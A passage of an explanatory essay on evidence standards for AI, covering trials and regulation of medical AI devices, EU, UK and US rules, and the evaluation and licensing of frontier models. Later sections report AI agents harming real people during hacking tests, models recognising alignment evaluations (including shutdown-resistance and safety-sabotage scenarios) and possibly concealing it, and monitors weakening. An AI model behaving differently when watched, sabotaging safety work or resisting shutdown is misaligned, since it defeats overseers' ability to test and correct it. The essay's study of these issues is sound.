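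Studies using other methods found a similar shortage. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of randomised trials for six of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined 36 programs that analyse images of the eye, nearly all of them approved in the EU. Seven had no published evidence of performance. The others had 131 studies between them, but the program affected patients' care in only 11 of these, and only one was randomised.

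### What 8,532 registered studies show

More trials may be coming. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, found 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that also accepts studies from other countries. About 78% started in 2020 or later.

Most of these studies are at an early stage. Rokach classified 38% as tests on past records and 21% as silent trials, which leaves at most 41% in which anyone uses the output. These shares are approximate because language models classified the studies from their descriptions. About 30% of the studies were randomised, but some of those use AI only to analyse data from a trial of something else.

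The studies are also small, with a median of 193 participants. By the earlier formula, a randomised trial of that size has 80% power only if the algorithm cuts a complication rate of 20% to about 6.5%, which few algorithms are likely to do.

Universities and other non-profit institutions sponsored 83% of the studies in the registry, so much of the research on medical AI comes from people who don't sell it. In the FDA count, by contrast, companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

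### Obstacles and proposed remedies

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This route accounted for 96.7% of the 691 devices above. The manufacturer can often show equivalence with stored images, and sometimes without any clinical test. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of devices had no reported clinical testing and 8.6% had a reported formal trial. If the first device in a chain of clearances never had an outcome trial, later ones can be cleared without one too.

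Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence. Developers would test the device on diverse stored data before clearance, study it in at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then run a trial with patient-centred endpoints in at least 2,000. A trial of 2,000 patients is large enough only for common outcomes. In the first section's example, complications fall from 10% to 8%, and a trial of that size could not distinguish the fall from chance. Because the largest trial would come after clearance, a company would have little reason to finish it unless the clearance would otherwise expire.

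**Trials bring no commercial reward.** Abulibdeh and colleagues report that investors in start-ups value FDA clearance more than evidence of benefit. Insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not patients do better. Suppose a company sells a million scan readings a year at $10 each, and a trial would cost $6 million. If buyers pay $10 either way, the company loses the $6 million and risks an embarrassing result. If they would pay $12 for a program with proven benefit, a successful trial would pay for itself in three years. With a 50% chance of success, the expected payback time doubles to six years, by which time the company may have replaced the program. A competitor may also win clearance by showing that its program is similar, without paying for a trial.

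The proposed remedy is for insurers and public payers to tie payment to demonstrated benefit. This would reward the company that ran the trial only if payers did not automatically pay the same higher price for similar products.

Trials across several sites can be costly. A trial in ten hospitals may have to connect the algorithm to several kinds of record system, train staff at each site and agree on one definition of each outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest public grants and shared data standards. Legal uncertainty adds to the work. The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) asked for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research. The answer can determine which approvals a hospital needs. In the EU, a 2026 law made it easier for companies to test AI medical devices in real conditions before sale, subject to safeguards.

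Even completed trials often don't report the figures buyers need. Only nine of the 34 trials in the FDA count reported results for any subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity and none by language. Buyers outside the US have even less information. Ong and colleagues found that the FDA was the only regulator in their review to publish the clinical evidence behind its approvals. Abulibdeh and colleagues want developers to register every evaluation of patient-facing AI in advance, with a public protocol, so that unfavourable results are harder to hide. But to learn what happened to its own patients, a hospital would still have to link the algorithm's log to later diagnoses and deaths, which are often in another institution's records.

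Monitoring is rare partly because no one has the responsibility or the budget for it. The manufacturer knows the model but not the patients, while the hospital has the patients' records but may not know how the model works. Each can assume that the other is monitoring it. A hospital that runs 30 algorithms and spends half a day a week monitoring each one needs three full-time staff for the work.

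A UK commission on medical AI recommended in September 2026 that contracts between manufacturers and health care providers state who controls which risks. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the aim is to avoid leaving front-line staff with the whole burden after deployment. Someone must still pay to manage the risks that a contract assigns. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that supported the commission's research, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service (NHS) had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

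### Who can require evidence

| Body | What it requires now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US FDA | For most AI devices, similarity to a device on sale; afterwards, reports of serious harm and some malfunctions | Seldom requires an outcome trial |
| European Union | Clinical evaluation and surveillance of medical devices; monitoring of high-risk AI in other fields too | Most requirements for high-risk AI start in 2027 or 2028 |
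| UK regulator (MHRA) | Registration of devices, and surveillance by their manufacturers | Many manufacturers place their own software in the lowest risk class |
| Purchasers | Whatever they write into the contract | No routine appraisal like that for medicines |

The FDA's decisions matter beyond the United States, because manufacturers use its clearance to sell in countries whose regulators cannot assess AI themselves. The agency requires clinical evidence for the highest-risk devices, but only three of the 691 devices cleared up to 2023 were subject to that requirement.

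The EU's AI Act also covers systems outside medicine. Its *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy. A provider can comply without running a trial or showing that the system benefits anyone.

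The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The regulation left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026 and did not postpone Article 72, so the monitoring duty formally applies already. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* also treats it as applying already. But providers can hardly check compliance with requirements that have not started, so the duty will probably have little practical effect until they do. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

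Systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, which gives it a reason not to fix the program. The loophole is smaller for medical devices because separate EU rules already require manufacturers to monitor them after sale, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

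In the UK, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants new AI models to start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation through evidence from real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also lists continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information on each device and stronger enforcement powers. HTN adds that the enforcement powers could include fines. These proposals are not yet law, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) states only that a cross-government response will follow.

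A supervised period ("L-plates") would limit the harm from a bad model but, like the acne pilot in Utah, would not show whether patients did better with the model than they would have without it. The regulator could fix this by requiring a control group during that period.

Purchasers can demand evidence without a new law, even for products that regulators do not cover. In the UK, software that only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Yet such voice tools are a major part of an AI programme on which NHS England plans to spend £10 billion over three years. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* contrasts this programme with new medicines, which go through a formal appraisal and usually need evidence from randomised trials before the NHS adopts them widely.

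A health service could turn a staged rollout into a stepped-wedge trial for little more than the cost of collecting the data. NHS England expects £41 billion in benefits from its programme, so even an expensive evaluation would cost little in comparison.

### Véliz's case for trials in lending, hiring and sentencing

The philosopher Carissa Véliz wants to extend trials to algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job, a home or a prison sentence, with an agency like the FDA to check them. She points to a system at Michigan's unemployment agency that falsely accused 34,000 people of fraud. Her main argument is that predictions can be self-fulfilling. If many employers use an algorithm that rates someone as a poor worker, that person's failure to find a job will look like proof that the algorithm was right.

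Véliz proposes a trial in which the algorithm scores all applicants but influences decisions for only half of them. People assess the other half without seeing the scores. Suppose they hire 200 of the 1,000 applicants in this control group, including 80 whom the algorithm would have rejected. A year later, managers who have not seen the scores rate 60 of those 80 as good workers, and 90 of the other 120. Both shares are 75%, so the score did not predict who would do well among the people hired.

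The employer learns nothing from this about the 800 applicants it turned down. To find out whether the algorithm improves hiring, the employer also has to compare the two groups as a whole, for example by the number of good workers each produced. Such a trial measures the effect of using the algorithm, and an algorithm that relies only on correlations could still do well in it. Véliz therefore goes too far in suggesting that trials would reveal whether an algorithm's predictions rest on causes.

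The bail experiment in Wisconsin showed that such trials are feasible, but employers and lenders, like device manufacturers, have little incentive to run them. The law has changed since Véliz wrote in 2021 that anyone could use such algorithms without oversight. National Law Review lists employment, credit and law enforcement among the uses that the EU will regulate as high-risk from December 2027. But the EU will not require a randomised trial for any of them.

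### Delay and proportionality

The main argument against requiring trials before wide use is that people lose the benefit of a good tool while they wait. Industry groups that welcomed the UK commission's report stressed "proportionate" rules and predictable routes to market. Policy researcher Kev Coleman, quoted in the trade magazine 24x7, warns that poorly designed regulation could jeopardise AI's contribution to American health care.

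The strength of this argument depends on how often tools do harm and how long a trial takes. Suppose a new tool has a 30% chance of preventing 100 serious complications a year, a 10% chance of causing 100, and a 60% chance of making no difference. Suppose also that hospitals would use it for ten years and that nobody would notice its effect without a trial.

| | Expected complications prevented over ten years |
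|---|---|
| Adopt at once | 200 |
| Two-year trial, then adopt only if it helps | 240 |
| Four-year trial, then adopt only if it helps | 180 |

The two-year trial is better than immediate adoption, and it also saves hospitals from paying for a tool that does nothing. The four-year trial is worse than immediate adoption. If the chance of harm were 2% instead of 10%, immediate adoption would prevent 280 complications and be better than both trials. The example assumes that the trial's result is correct and leaves out patients who benefit during the trial.

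These figures support the view that riskier programs should need more evidence. An appointment-scheduling program can go into use with simple monitoring because its mistakes are usually visible and reversible, but a program that decides which cancer scans a doctor never sees should have a trial first, because patients may not discover its mistakes for years. By this standard, Abulibdeh and colleagues ask for too much when they call on the FDA to require advance registration of prospective trials for all class II and III devices before clearance. All 691 devices cleared up to 2023 were in class II, so the rule would cover software that only takes measurements as well as software that looks for cancer.

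Risk also depends on where people use a tool. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Such a centre can monitor its model more easily because it has the patients' records and can correct the model itself, but its staff may be reluctant to find fault with a colleague's work.

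Adopting a tool before testing it is risky because users may later refuse to work without it, as some of METR's developers did, and a health service that has already paid for it has less reason to look for evidence against it. Choosing the first sites at random avoids most of the delay of testing before adoption and still provides a control group.

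## Applying the phases to general-purpose AI models

Evaluators rely on a system's stated use to decide whom to test it on, which outcome to measure and what to compare it with. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no stated use. The same model may write software for one person and explain a blood test to another, so no single endpoint covers its effects. It also has no defined group of users, and nobody sets the dose. One person asks it a question a month, while another talks to it for hours every evening.

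A model can also harm people who never used it, such as someone who loses their savings to a fraudster who used the model to write messages. The closest parallel in medicine is antibiotic resistance, which harms people who never took the drug. A trial that follows only its own patients will not detect that harm.

Testing every use separately is impractical. Suppose a model has 1,000 common uses and five groups of users. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within about eight percentage points takes 100 test cases for each combination, so evaluators would need 500,000 cases with reliable answers. If they repeated the tests after an update that did not affect accuracy, about 250 of the 5,000 combinations would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

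The problem shrinks once someone builds the model into a product with a stated use. AI Consult in Kenya runs on a general-purpose model, but it has a single purpose, so researchers could test it in an ordinary field trial. Such products need an extra kind of test because users can ask a language model for anything. Zhou gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. Staff might ask it for treatment advice, so testers should include such requests and count how often the assistant declines them.

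Many people use the models directly, however, so developers and governments also test the models themselves.

### What fills each phase today

| Phase | General-purpose models today | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digital testing | Tests of knowledge, dangerous capabilities and behaviour in simulated settings | Measurable pass marks fixed in advance |
| 2. Laboratory testing | Studies of people doing set tasks with and without the model | Most uses and most groups of users |
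| 3. Field trial | Release to selected users first | A control group |
| 4. Surveillance | Usage monitoring and incident reports | What happened to people afterwards |

Digital testing of general-purpose models includes checking whether they could help someone do serious damage, which is seldom a concern with a tumour detector. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable of their time, in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

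Tests of dangerous capabilities can themselves cause harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October the institute could resume most of its testing. Unlike an ordinary algorithm in digital testing, an agent with internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part.

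Developers use their own safety policies to decide how to respond to evaluation results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published such policies by 2025, but the policies contain few firm commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" with no way to measure them, and most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. A drug trial protocol this vague would let the company decide after the trial what counted as success.

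In laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities, researchers give some participants the model and others only their usual tools. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 this way with 50 biologists and 50 students. The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy than those with only the internet. This difference could be due to chance, but each group had only about 25 biologists, so the study could not rule out a sizeable effect either. Such an inconclusive result is not enough for the model's developer, who needs to show that any added danger is small, as in a non-inferiority trial.

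The usual substitute for a field trial is staged release. OpenAI, for example, opened GPT-3 to people on a waiting list in June 2020 and dropped the list in November 2021. A staged release can reveal faults before they affect many people, but like the acne pilot in Utah it has no control group. It is also unlikely to reveal rare harms. If 10,000 selected users cause or suffer no serious incident, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as three per 10,000, or 30,000 incidents among 100 million users. The rate among the general public could be even higher, because a developer is unlikely to admit fraudsters to its first group.

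A developer could turn a waiting list into a trial by drawing names at random and comparing those who get access with those still waiting. This would measure effects on users, such as changes in their grades or working hours, but not harm to outsiders, because a fraudster in one group can cheat someone in the other. To measure such harm, researchers would have to randomise whole towns or organisations, and even then a cyberattack could come from outside the town or organisation it harms.

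After release, developers can monitor how people use models that run on the developers' servers. They know how many conversations took place, so they could calculate rates of harm, which medical incident databases cannot provide. But they seldom learn what a user did next, and they have no record of how people use models downloaded to their own computers.

### Google's scheme for health AI

Google has published its own staged scheme for evaluating health uses of general-purpose models, in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026). Because these models have many possible uses, the paper selects "critical user journeys" to evaluate. Each is a series of steps that a particular kind of user takes towards a goal, such as a member of the public checking symptoms or a doctor drafting a discharge summary.

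For each journey, evaluators assess accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, because an answer can be accurate but unsafe, or accurate and safe but too complicated to follow. They also decide which danger matters most. When someone checks symptoms, the main danger is that the model fails to mention a sign that needs urgent care, while in a discharge summary it is a false or missing fact.

The scheme has three stages: developing the base model, developing a product from it, and monitoring the product in use. Evaluators can use the same three methods at every stage. Multiple-choice questions are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are unrealistic, and some may have leaked into the training data. A second language model can grade many long answers, though it may score wordy answers, or answers like its own, too highly. Expert review is the most realistic method but also the slowest. Montgomery-Taylor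 and colleagues note that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more.

The grading model can also score conversations with simulated patients who hold back details until the system asks for them. But simulated conversations did not predict real users' difficulties in the Oxford study, so a good score justifies moving on to tests with people but cannot replace them.

Google's scheme often uses silent trials, clinical pilots or staged rollouts before a full release, but no stage requires a controlled trial of whether people's health improves. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Google, describe tracking health outcomes as a long-term ideal for monitoring. They also let each product's team set its own pass marks. This makes sense because a wrong answer about chest pain matters more than one about sunburn, but outsiders can check the result only if the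 team publishes its marks before the test.

### A trial of chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT for psychosocial side effects, which accuracy scores don't measure. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how the chatbot communicated (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and in the kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

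Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed to do better than text on loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

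The last result got the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence of cause, because the participants chose how long to talk. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 60% of them become heavy users, compared with 20% of the others. Then even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, 180 of the 320 heavy users (56%) are lonely, but only 120 of the 680 light users (18%) are. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes most of this difference, but not the effect of, say, a breakup during the month that makes someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

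The trial also had no control group without a chatbot, so it could compare versions of ChatGPT but not show whether ChatGPT itself makes people lonelier. A trial of the dose, meaning time spent with the chatbot, would randomly assign daily limits, including zero. Such trials matter because time spent is the easiest measure for a company to collect, and a company that judged its chatbot by it would count heavy use as a success even if it made people lonelier.

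### Test awareness

A language model may respond differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not a trial is under way. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, but a model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

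The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended when it has an opportunity not to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which the model works as an assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and the testers look for attempts to sabotage safety research.

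Anthropic found such suspicions in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The tests were different, so the two figures do not measure a trend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the suspicions were most common in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as ones where a model might resist shutdown.

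Evaluators normally infer that a system will behave in use as it did on similar test cases. That inference is weaker if the system can tell when it is being tested, even when the cases look realistic. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 tests but suspects that it is being tested in 960 of them. If all 1,000 tests count, the rule of three puts the rate of bad behaviour below about 0.3%. If the model might behave differently when it suspects nothing, only the other 40 count, and the limit rises to about 7.5%. Those 40 may also be unusual cases, so even the higher limit is uncertain.

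A model that suspects it is being tested has not necessarily changed its behaviour. It may behave the same way regardless, or it may suspect tests just as often in real use. Conversely, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to conceal this better. Bad results remain informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test is probably no safer elsewhere. But a decision to release a model depends on good results, and these become less informative.

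The Institute for Security and Technology therefore wants to rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This approach helps only if monitoring works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

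### Proposals for approval before release

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). It would sort algorithms into classes by complexity and possible harm, set rules on disclosure and use, and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Tutt argued that lawsuits after harm had occurred would not be enough, because it is hard to foresee what a learning algorithm will do or decide who is to blame. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also called for approval before release.

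The most detailed recent plan comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company the plan would regulate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants Congress to regulate frontier models. Stanton (2026) describes the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check it for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release. Internal use matters because a company's staff may rely on a model long before the public sees it.

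Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026) give its length as 60 to 90 days in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Anthropic already waits 14 days, which is long enough to repeat many digital tests but half as long as the loneliness trial.

Tutt's agency would require evidence of benefit, as the FDA does for drugs. Amodei's plan would assess only danger, so a useless but harmless model would pass. That is closer to how governments certify aircraft, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same comparison for an earlier Anthropic proposal. It contrasts that proposal with one from OpenAI, in which the evaluator could not block a release.

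The threshold for blocking a model could also be very high. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic set it at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Small harms to millions of users, such as loneliness or lost skills, would be unlikely to meet that threshold.

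### State laws on frontier developers

Congress has not passed any of these plans, but three states have laws for large frontier developers. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
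| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois | From the start of 2027 | Similar to New York's, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of the three requires a regulator to approve a model before release, or a developer to show that it benefits anyone. The Illinois audits go furthest, but an auditor can mainly check whether a company kept the promises in its own framework. If the framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, almost any conduct complies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require what California and New York do, plus regular risk reports with a published review by an independent evaluator.

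A federal law could also weaken these rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft bill would give the federal government that power but override state AI laws. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), who finds Anthropic's safety standards inadequate, agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

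### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out rivals. If the fixed costs of testing are $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on testing, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Sacks also says the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

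He also objected to the draft bill's definition of a frontier model as one that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that this definition would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size costs $50 million today and the price halves every two years, it will cost about $9 million in five years.

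A revenue threshold answers much of this objection. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In a proposal for similar rules, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. But exempting small companies leaves a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies, so for downloadable models a check before release is worth more than any amount of monitoring afterwards, whatever the size of the company.

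Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine its plan closely, but it doesn't refute the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and asked whether the industry should police itself. Amodei now writes that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The thresholds and pass marks will show how far the plan lives up to that, so someone other than the companies should set them.

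Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will do more to set the pace of its effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence. If they are right, approving models would do little about many ordinary harms. In the Turkish school trial, for example, both chatbots ran on GPT-4 but only one clearly lowered exam scores, so a regulator's approval of GPT-4 would not have helped the school choose between them.

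Resilience works less well against sudden harms that are hard to reverse, such as a biological attack, because institutions may have no chance to learn from the first one. The case for approval before release is strongest for these harms. A regulator could concentrate on them and rely on trials of particular uses for tutors, medical assistants and other products.
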